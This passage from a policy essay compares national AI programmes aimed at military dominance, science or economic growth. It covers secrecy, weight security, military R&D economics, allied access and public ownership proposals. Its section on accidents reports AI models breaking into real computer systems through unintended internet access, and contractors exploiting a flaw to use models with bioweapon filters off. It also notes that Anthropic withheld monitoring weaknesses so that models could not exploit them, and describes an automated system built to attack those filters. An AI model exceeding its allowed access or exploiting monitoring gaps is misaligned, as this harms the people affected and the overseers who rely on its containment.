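| Research methods | Hide | Publish, except those that would help someone make a weapon | Keep the most valuable ones; share standards and instructions |
| Progress | Hide, except what might deter a rival | Publish, including failures | Publish test results for products; keep launch plans private |
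| Intentions | Hide plans for using the lead | Disclose | Disclose, apart from business plans |

A government that wants to deter a rival can't keep its weapons entirely secret, because the rival has to know about them to be deterred. Hiding progress can also provoke a rival, as Soviet secrecy did during the missile gap. A government that wants only a limited military advantage needs less secrecy than one that wants dominance, because it can buy models that everyone knows about and hide only how its forces use them.

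### The case for secrecy

Theft could wipe out a lead that cost billions of dollars. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, interviewed over 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable weights. He said colleagues reported both flaws, but nobody fixed them for months.

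Methods may be even easier to steal. Laboratory researchers told the Harrises that a single idea could let a rival train models ten times as efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Former officials also described how Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through their relatives in China, first targeting a relative's health care or career and sometimes going as far as imprisonment.

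The Harrises conclude that the United States has no lead over China until it secures its laboratories. They think China could copy an American project's work just before the project reached superintelligence, sabotage the project and let Chinese companies finish first. If they are right, a dominance programme with poor security would be worse than no programme, because it would pay for its rival's research.

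Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't check it. Intelligence officers spend their careers on espionage and may overestimate how often it succeeds. But some cases are public. Lisa Thiergart, who helps to lead an industry group on AI security, described in a talk (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*) how a Google engineer left with over 500 documents on chip design. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Neither thief took a frontier model's weights, so the public record is better evidence that research leaks than that states routinely steal weights.

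### Five levels of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gives companies and governments a common scale for security. Its five levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to increasingly capable attackers.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
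| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with good access |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary work | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL5 is defined with less certainty than SL4. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks at its level, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 SL4 attacks a year, but they reserve their largest operations for a handful of targets. A programme that openly sought dominance would almost certainly be one of those targets.

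No leading company is known to be near SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3, with some well below and a few starting on parts of SL4. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments.

Anthropic's current security standard covers attacks by criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not by states that use newly discovered chains of software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's account of the company's document. Anthropic admits that it can't stop those states and says that no other frontier developer can either. It aims to complete most of a long list of improvements by July 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). A government that took over a frontier developer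 tomorrow would therefore have to rebuild the developer's security before it could rely on keeping a lead.

### Guarding an idea

A model's weights are one very large file stored in a few known places, which makes them easier to protect. If the file is a terabyte and the data centre limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to copy it out, which gives the guards time to notice. A limit like this can't stop someone from describing a training method in conversation.

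*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to methods, with the help of 20 experts. It lists 44 ways to steal a method. The experts worried most about people, including staff who give too much away in casual conversation. A stolen model is useful at once, but using a stolen method takes enough chips and skilled engineers. A rival with those resources, however, can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards.

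Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each worker only what their task requires. At the second level, researchers informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, each compartment has a formal list of members. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff have to report personal relationships and get approval for what they publish. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, nobody may work on protected methods from home, and some staff might live on site.

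Researchers dislike compartments because they cut them off from most of their colleagues. A laboratory of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might combine their ideas. If managers divide it into five sealed compartments of 20, only 950 pairs remain, a loss of 81%. In return, a spy in one compartment learns a fifth of the secrets instead of all of them. The real loss should be smaller, because most pairs have little to teach each other and sensible managers would keep close collaborators together. But managers can't easily predict which researchers will need to talk to each other.

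During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman supervised young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. By his account, which he may have embellished, they solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months once he had permission to tell them about the bomb. They also found better ways to organise the work, and Feynman thought this was because they finally understood the task.

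The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed on the facts. Those who wanted strict protection and those who stressed its drawbacks both accepted that states were a threat and that the drawbacks were significant. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth protecting despite those drawbacks, which depends largely on the goal.

### Who leaves, and who never sees the work

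Strict vetting would exclude many AI researchers. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the research staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. The Harrises want the government to hire vetted foreigners through an existing scheme at the national laboratories, and to replace its slow clearance process. Thiergart also considers American clearances too slow for the industry, and the usual compartmentalisation too burdensome. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

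Nationality is also a crude guide to loyalty. Many of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists were immigrants. Its most damaging spies included Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

Secrecy also costs money. A hidden model has no customers, so it earns nothing and no outside users report its faults. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. A company that expects such orders has less reason to invest in a product.

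Anthropic is trying to sell its models while revealing less about how they work. A smaller model paraphrases some of the text that Fable 5 writes between the steps of a task, because a rival could use the original to train a copy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that in the company's tests this clearly reduced what a copied model gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust". The defence may also make theft of the weights more likely, since people who can't learn enough by questioning a model have more reason to steal it.

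### When the slowdown is worth it

Suppose a programme starts three months ahead of its rival. If it works openly, it makes 24 months of progress in two years, and the rival copies everything and stays three months behind. If it works in secret, it slows by 15%, and the rival, which can no longer copy it, moves at 75% of the programme's original speed.

After two years, the secret programme has made 20.4 months' worth of progress and the rival has made 18. Secrecy has nearly doubled the gap between them, from 3 months' worth of progress to 5.4. If it had slowed the programme by 30% instead, the gap would have shrunk to 1.8. In general, secrecy widens the gap only if the slowed programme still progresses faster than the rival does without stolen or published work, which here means a slowdown of less than 25%.

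A programme that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival would accept the 15% slowdown. One that wants new medicines loses 3.6 months of its own progress and the discoveries that the rival's laboratories would have made with its methods. An economic programme falls in between, because it doesn't want competitors to copy its products but gains when its customers and suppliers understand them.

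All these figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Anthropic has begun to measure part of the slowdown. In May 2026 it doubted that working on isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and was doing ordinary work on them to see how much productivity it would lose. It hasn't published the result.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

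The best historical evidence on the lasting harm from secrecy comes from patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Each order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention or applying abroad. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

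*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), by the economist Daniel Gross, compares firms' patenting in fields where they had received secrecy orders with their patenting in other fields, and secret inventions with similar ones that had stayed open. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. But firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to turn into products, and fewer later inventions built on them.

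Officials chose these inventions because they mattered to the war, so the inventions probably differed from the others from the start. Demand for some of them would have fallen in peacetime anyway. But it is hard to explain the whole pattern by these differences, and the result should worry a government that expects to hide its AI methods for a few years and then hand them to industry. Companies might avoid research they expect the state to classify.

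Secrecy could do more or less harm in AI than it did with wartime patents. AI companies already keep many of their methods to themselves, so classification would take less away from the public than it did when inventors were trying to publish. But a patent order hid a finished invention, while a compartmentalised laboratory also separates researchers who are still looking for one. AI also moves faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, so a three-year secrecy order could outlast a method's usefulness.

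### What a civilian programme still has to guard

A thief could misuse a stolen model whatever the programme's stated purpose. If a model built for drug research can also design a toxin, it is as useful to a weapons laboratory as one built for an army. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever steals the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to be careful. A CERN for AI would therefore need an exception to its duty to publish.

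A programme's goal may still affect how hard another state tries to steal from it. A government that fears being disarmed will spend more on the theft than one that wants a cheaper chatbot. A civilian programme can also have less worth stealing, since it could use models whose weights are already public or buy access from a company and let that company protect the model.

If the programme does train powerful models, it can protect some more strongly than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger security for internal models that are more dangerous than the public ones, such as versions without safeguards that researchers use for testing. These models would be protected at about SL4 or higher, while most staff worked under ordinary rules.

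The goals therefore differ more in what the programme publishes than in how closely it guards its weights. A science programme can keep its weights secret and still publish its experiments, test results and plans. A commercial developer may have to publish some of this by law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. But the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military programme could avoid the Act's disclosure rules. It could also avoid much of the scrutiny of legislators and judges.

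### Accidents and warning signs

Secrecy can make AI safer by slowing the spread of dangerous methods. Some techniques that improve a finished model are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry that small groups could use them to make public models more dangerous. Anthropic left the weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of its public risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data, because an AI that had read about them might exploit them.

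But secrecy also hides accidents from people who could learn from them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times and had broken into real computer systems in three cases. It reported the break-ins on 30 July and, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributed them to a wrongly configured test environment. If OpenAI had been a classified project, Anthropic might not have reviewed its tests.

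In April 2026 a tip from an outsider also led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use its models beyond their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks.

AI may soon replace some of these outsiders. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with the best human entries in a public contest. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the contest took weeks or months. A secret programme could run such a system without telling anyone. But Anthropic had told the system to attack those filters, so the results don't show that it could find problems nobody was looking for, such as the contractors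 and the wrongly configured tests.

Compartmentalisation can cause accidents. During the Manhattan Project, workers at Oak Ridge stored enriched uranium in water without knowing that water reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. Security rules had kept them from learning how the bomb worked. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain it. An engineer who sees only one part of an AI system could similarly miss a danger that arises when colleagues connect that part to another.

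A warning about danger also reveals progress, which is a problem for a dominance programme. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The announcement alerted the public to a risk but also showed foreign intelligence agencies roughly how far OpenAI had got. A science programme loses little by giving such a warning. The leaders of a dominance programme would be tempted to wait until they were certain of the danger, and by then it might be too late for others to prepare. The internal reports that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would come well before a danger justified a pause, but only people inside the project would see them.

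A state may still want its rival to avoid accidents. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, spoke publicly about the locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. He did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them better behaved and also far more useful. A dominance programme that shared such a method with its rival would give away part of its lead.

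## Who gets the benefits?

A dominance programme that keeps a method from its rival usually has to keep it from its own hospitals and factories too, because anything they use can leak. Supporters reply that military research eventually enriches everyone, and point to the internet, the jet airliner and satellite navigation. Those examples are real, but they are the successes that people remember. Economists have tried to measure the effect of all military research, including the projects that led nowhere.

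### What military research has done for civilian economies

A defence laboratory might hold back civilian industry by hiring its engineers, or help it by paying for ideas that companies go on to develop. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) found that it helps. The study covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make the funding look more useful than it is. To avoid this bias, the study relied on funding changes that could be predicted from national defence research, because defence budgets depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's prospects. When government funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, companies in that industry raised their own research spending by 5% to 6%, and the extra research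 made them more productive.

Suppose a government pays for $100 million of research in an industry and companies pay for $400 million. An extra $10 million of public money, a 10% increase, then brings in $20 million to $24 million of private money, an increase of 5% to 6%. Applying the same percentages to AI would be a mistake. If a state spent $10 billion a year on AI research and companies spent $200 billion, an extra $1 billion from the state would bring in $10 billion to $12 billion from companies, which is hard to believe while chips and good researchers are scarce.

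Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are less encouraging about defence. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, and the main funders of medical and basic science. They kept the changes that didn't seem to be a response to the economy and tracked productivity for 15 years after each. Their measure of productivity excludes growth that comes from more workers or equipment.

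When civilian research raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, but the gain became clear only after eight years or more. Defence research produced a gain between two and eight years later in the main calculation, but there was no good evidence that it lasted. For each extra dollar of defence research, companies' own stock of research rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. A study that covered only the early years would find the benefit that Van Reenen and his co-authors found, but not the later reversal.

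Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest two explanations. Governments classify military work, and they spend much of the money on improving particular products. Up to 66 cents of an extra defence dollar went on development, while up to 32 cents of an extra civilian dollar went on basic research, which other people can build on more easily. But the defence estimates are very imprecise, and the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. For example, the Pentagon's research agency connected the first computers of the internet's predecessor in 1969, but most American households didn't go online until around 2000.

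The return on civilian research is easier to grasp with an example. Take an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year. At the American post-war average, its government's accumulated research would be worth about 6.6% of that, or $66 billion. Adding 1% costs $660 million. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that the direct effect is to raise output by about 0.11%, or $1.1 billion a year. The annual return is therefore

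$1.1 billion / $0.66 billion = 1.67, or 167%.

Their own estimates of the return range from 140% to 210%. The direct effect is smaller than the full 0.2% partly because states and cities also build more schools, universities and roads after civilian research budgets rise, and these raise productivity too. A government would still have to wait most of a decade for such returns, longer than most politicians stay in office.

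### A war that helped and a moonshot that didn't

The record of the Second World War looks much better for military research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines, weapons and much else. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions it funded and found that clusters of high-tech invention grew up in the places and technologies that received the money, along with new firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Inventors and companies seem to have gone where others already were, so the clusters kept growing after the war money stopped.

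Some of that growth may have come at the expense of other places, for example if an engineer left Ohio to work on electronics in Boston. The office also tended to hire the best laboratories, which might have done well anyway. Wartime patent secrecy did lasting harm, so the programme may have helped industry partly because so much of its work became public after the war.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studies the space race, which a civilian agency ran for a geopolitical purpose. NASA gave contracts to firms that were strong in useful technologies, so comparing its contractors with other firms would credit NASA with strengths the contractors already had. To avoid this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needs, then searched American patents from before 1958 for industries and counties that already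 specialised in them. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

Kantor and Whalley explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that firms with the right skills grew by 35% to 50%, but neighbouring industries and counties gained little. The contractors became bigger without becoming much more productive. Each dollar that NASA spent added about 30 cents to output, whereas ordinary government spending typically adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The NASA estimate is uncertain, since Kantor and Whalley put the gain at $1.60 per dollar in a 2023 version of the paper. They also warned in that version that they would miss benefits from NASA's own centres and from universities, and any gains outside manufacturing or abroad.

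Fieldhouse and Mertens, by contrast, found that when they counted only changes in NASA's budget, national productivity still rose by about 0.2% for each 1% added to the stock of research, though later than usual. Both results can be right. If a NASA contractor in California developed a better way to design circuits and a bank in New York benefited 12 years later, national figures could show the gain, but a comparison of factories in neighbouring counties would not.

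The four studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different outcomes and cover different periods. Defence money can raise companies' research spending without making the country lastingly richer, and it can build up one region without doing much for the national average. Fieldhouse and Mertens begin in 1948, after the wartime research that Gross and Sampat studied had ended. The kind of research seems to matter more than whether the agency is military. NASA was civilian, but Kantor thinks it mostly sped up and combined existing ideas, and he expects more from programmes that fund fundamental science.

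A dominance programme may produce civilian benefits, but a government shouldn't count on them to justify the budget. It can make them more likely by paying for basic research at universities and setting dates for declassifying the results. The funding may also increase research abroad. Van Reenen and colleagues found that when one government funded research in an industry, companies in the same industry in other countries spent more on research too. A government whose goal is science would welcome this, but one seeking dominance would see it as losing some of its advantage.

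### Who may use the strongest model

Satellite navigation shows how a military owner can share a technology while keeping a better version for itself. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, killing 269 people, President Reagan promised that civilians could use the American Global Positioning System free of charge once it was ready. But the military deliberately made the public signal less accurate, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres while a soldier's was much more accurate. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000.

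An AI programme could do the same by releasing a weaker model. At home, the goal determines whether the armed forces, researchers or firms come first. It also affects what other countries can use and what everyone pays:

| | Military dominance | Science | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Some access, in return for loyalty or supplies | Access on the merit of the project | Access as customers |
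| Other countries | Little or none | Published results; dangerous tools only under supervision | Access as customers, unless the law forbids it |
| Price | Set by political bargaining | Free or close to it | Somewhere between the running cost and what users will pay |

Bostrom thinks a host government might stop companies from selling AI abroad, and might keep the best models from its own citizens because of their military uses. Even a programme with economic goals could face pressure to restrict access.

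A high price can exclude people as effectively as a ban. Suppose a model costs $1 to run for each task, and the task is worth $10 to a bank, $3 to a hospital and $1.50 to a school. A company that charged everyone the same price would make the most profit, $9, by charging $10 and serving only the bank. A government that charged $1 would serve all three, who would gain $11.50 between them, but taxpayers would then have to pay for training the model. A company might give the hospital and the school a discount, as software firms often do, but only if it could stop the bank from claiming it.

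### What happened to Britain

A country that helps build another state's decisive technology may later lose access to it. Britain's scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible and shared their findings with the United States. By early 1943 the Americans had a much larger programme and were sharing less with the British, partly because they suspected that Britain wanted a commercial advantage after the war.

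Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to a third party. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the work. Churchill also accepted that the American president would decide what industrial benefits Britain could have after the war. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, including a group at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders signed another paper, which promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat.

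The United States stopped keeping these promises once the leaders who made them were no longer in office. The agreements were secret, most members of Congress did not know about them, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 paper after Roosevelt died. In August 1946 the McMahon Act, which put American atomic energy under civilian control, also banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

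Britain kept one bargaining chip, a claim to half the uranium the two countries were buying from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up part of that claim, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for limited technical information. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

An ally that joins an AI programme today would be wise to ask for a public treaty that the legislature has approved. Better still, it could keep something the leading state needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. An ally that relies on the leading state's goodwill can end up paying for its own programme, as Britain did with nuclear weapons, and the leading state then has another nuclear or AI power to deal with.

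### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. His Atoms for Peace programme was generous, and it helped improve the image of nuclear technology and of the United States, which led the field. But it didn't replace the military goal, and the American stockpile grew from over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1960.

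The shared bank of uranium never became important. Instead, the United States made agreements with dozens of individual countries, trained their scientists and helped them build research reactors. Much secret information became public at a conference in Geneva in 1955. Hospitals in many countries gained radioactive isotopes for diagnosis and treatment. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors now check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

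The programme also spread the means to make bombs. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed, both in return for a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, which it described as peaceful. In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade fuel for it, but stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% in 2010 and said it needed the fuel for that reactor.

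It is hard to say how much proliferation the programme caused, because India already had capable physicists, and France and China built bombs without needing American reactors. Without the programme, countries might also have developed nuclear technology with no inspectors. But its history suggests that a promise of peaceful use gives little assurance unless someone can check it, and that cutting off supplies to a country that depends on them can push it to make its own.

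Sharing a model's weights would be harder to supervise than sharing a reactor. A reactor stays where it is, and an inspector can weigh its fuel, but a country that has received the weights can copy them without anyone knowing. Selling access would be easier to supervise, because the leading state would run the model in its own data centres, where it could watch for misuse and cut off a customer within minutes. That is safer for the supplier, but it leaves the customer about as dependent as Iran was on American fuel.

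### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would let other countries own part of the companies that develop AGI, as well as have access to AGI itself. One or more ordinary companies would develop it, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate safety but promise not to seize the companies or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom thinks the present situation is fairly close to this, since several of the largest AI developers and chip designers have publicly traded shares.

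Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to what they own, and a rival country could buy shares too, perhaps up to a limit of 20%. Control could be distributed differently from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, one class of share carries 1 vote, another 10 and a third 1,000. If a company had 990 shares with 1 vote each and 10 shares with 1,000 votes each, the holders of those 10 would receive 1% of the profits and have 91% of the votes. A government could offer the shares with the most votes to countries that accepted its safety rules.

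To make the host's promises believable, the company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Its data centres could also require regular signed messages from foreign governments. If six countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least three to keep running, no single country could shut them down. Any four could do so by withholding their messages, for instance if the host tried to seize the company.

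Bostrom compares his model with three others:

- **A Manhattan Project for AGI** would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States, need a great deal of public money, and concentrate power in a security agency.
- **A CERN for AGI** would be fairer between countries and might be more acceptable to the great powers. But it would also need public money and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world.
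- **An Intelsat for AGI** comes closest to his own proposal. Intelsat was an organisation of governments, based in Washington, that built a worldwide network of communications satellites from the 1960s.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed the Intelsat model for AGI in 2025 as a way for states to share both control and returns. Each member of Intelsat had votes roughly in proportion to its investment and its use of the satellites, with an extra chamber in which every country had one vote. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained influence over time. They also earned money, which gave them a reason to stay. Private investors could not invest directly, and Bostrom sees that as a weakness because wealthy and well-connected shareholders would resist attempts to seize the project. The Soviet Union stayed out and built a rival system, Intersputnik. None of these models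 would prevent a competing AI programme unless states also agreed not to run one.

Bostrom also argues that his open investment model is more equal than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and at 0.96 for a project that belongs equally to all Americans and to nobody else. The gap is small, and the two kinds of inequality are quite different. Under the state project, a cleaner in Ohio would have as large a stake as an American billionaire, while a cleaner in Lagos would have none. With open investment, neither cleaner would have a stake unless they had savings, and the richest 1% of people would probably own about half of the company. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who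 can't afford them, and that states could tax the profits and spend some of the revenue on foreign aid.

The largest weakness is that the host might break its promise. Bostrom notes that an AGI company might earn enormous profits while taking people's jobs, which would make it a tempting target for politicians. The company might fend off a takeover by warning about competition from China, but probably not for ever. A host that expected the company's product to decide the balance of power would have even more reason to take control, so the promise is least believable under the military goal. China might also buy shares and still build its own AGI, because a dividend wouldn't help it if the United States stopped selling it the best models. Bostrom accepts this and claims only that investors would be somewhat less desperate to race. His model is meant for the years before superintelligence,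 and he leaves open what comes afterwards.

### Should the public own half?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The tax would break the kind of promise on which Bostrom's model depends. The shares would carry votes, so the government could also influence what the companies do. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that AI could change every American's life and might one day escape human control, and asked who would own that future. He argues that the companies built AI from the public's "collective intelligence", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*.

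The bill would put the shares in a fund under an independent commission. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and produce hundreds of billions of dollars a year for direct payments, health care, education and housing (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). An annual payment of $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion, or roughly 5% of the fund.

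Paying that much could be difficult, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not making a profit. Asked about this, Sanders said that the public couldn't lose: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The public would get the shares for free, but a company without profits has nothing to pay out, so the fund would have to wait or sell shares, and selling would reduce the public's control. Fortune (2026) considered the plan unlikely to become law.

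A Gizmodo commentator wished Sanders had gone further and called for outright nationalisation of the leading laboratories, and thought President Trump's decision to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel had made it harder for Republicans to object. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes in large companies generally and say critics overlook the civic benefits.

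In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and partial government stakes in AI companies, including the stakes that Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He says both assume that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets". He argues that nobody knows in advance which products and methods will work, so companies have to compete to find out. Once the government is an owner, officials start to choose which firms and technologies deserve support, and Thierer fears this will harm both innovation and free speech. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

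A tax on profits would let the public share in the gains without giving officials votes on company boards. But it would raise little while the companies lose money, and accountants could keep it low afterwards. A levy paid in shares is harder to avoid, and the share price already reflects the profits that investors expect. The main economic risk of Sanders's plan is that investors would fear a second levy and put less money into the next generation of companies. Thierer's argument about competition is weaker against a fund that owned shares but never voted, as some public pension funds do. However, Sanders wants the votes because he cares about who directs the technology as well as who profits from it.

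Shareholder votes would also matter to a government that put military dominance first. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but a company half-owned by the state would find that much harder. The government would also be regulating a company whose share price funded cheques to its citizens, so it might be reluctant to order a long safety pause. An independent commission could help with both problems if the president couldn't dismiss its members.

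The Sanders fund would pay only Americans, although people around the world wrote the text that companies used to train their models. Its payments would also depend on the companies having something to sell. If the government reserved the best models for the armed forces, the public would own half of a company whose most valuable product earned only what the Pentagon chose to pay, and that money would come from taxpayers.

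## What do governments put first today?

As far as the public knows, no government reserves its country's strongest AI models for its armed forces. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy new models faster, because their staff had worse AI than the public did. He also promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

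The United States appears to be bidding for dominance if judged only by what it has promised, but a large customer trying to catch up if judged only by who has the best models. Budgets, command, access and the cases where one aim prevailed over a conflicting one help to decide between these readings.

### What American officials have asked for

The boldest proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme. The commission recommended giving AI and data centre companies multi-year contracts and giving their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. No such programme has appeared in public. The largest federal AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, has about $5 billion in commitments, roughly a fiftieth of what Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would cost in one year.

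Trump's foreword to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but the plan is mostly about industry. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarised the plan for Congress in January 2026 as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. A government that wanted to keep its best technology from everyone else would be unlikely to make exports a priority. The plan also encourages companies to publish model weights, which any foreign army can download.

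The stated goal of the Pentagon's AI strategy, which Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, is military dominance. It sets up seven fast projects, including drone swarms, AI agents that help manage battles, and a faster way to turn intelligence about an enemy's weapons into new American weapons. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". But he also set a target of giving the armed forces new models within 30 days of their public release, so the public would still get them first.

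GenAI.mil is the most widely used of the seven projects and also the most ordinary. It opened in December 2025 and gives military staff access to commercial chatbots. Graham reports that more than two million people used it in one week of September 2026. The project resembles Ding's plan for spreading a technology through an economy, except that it spreads the technology through the armed forces. It could make them more efficient, but the number of users doesn't show by how much.

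In August 2026 the White House published a broader strategy for military technology, the first with its title since 1995, according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. The difference may be deliberate, since private companies in several countries are improving AI too quickly for any state to count on staying far ahead. But all three fields come under the heading of "battlefield dominance", so the difference in wording is weak evidence that the government is less ambitious in AI.

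The undersea goal may worry a rival more than the AI goal because it includes hunting other countries' submarines as well as protecting American ones. AI that speeds up research on undersea sensing would help achieve the undersea goal.

The White House says AGI could bring fundamentally new opportunities and threats, and its strategy is to lead in such technologies so that a breakthrough elsewhere doesn't take the country by surprise. But it also accepts "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas, such as the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and asks officials to keep assessing where restraint would serve American interests. That leaves room for a joint, inspected halt on AI, although the White House doesn't propose one.

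### The Genesis Mission

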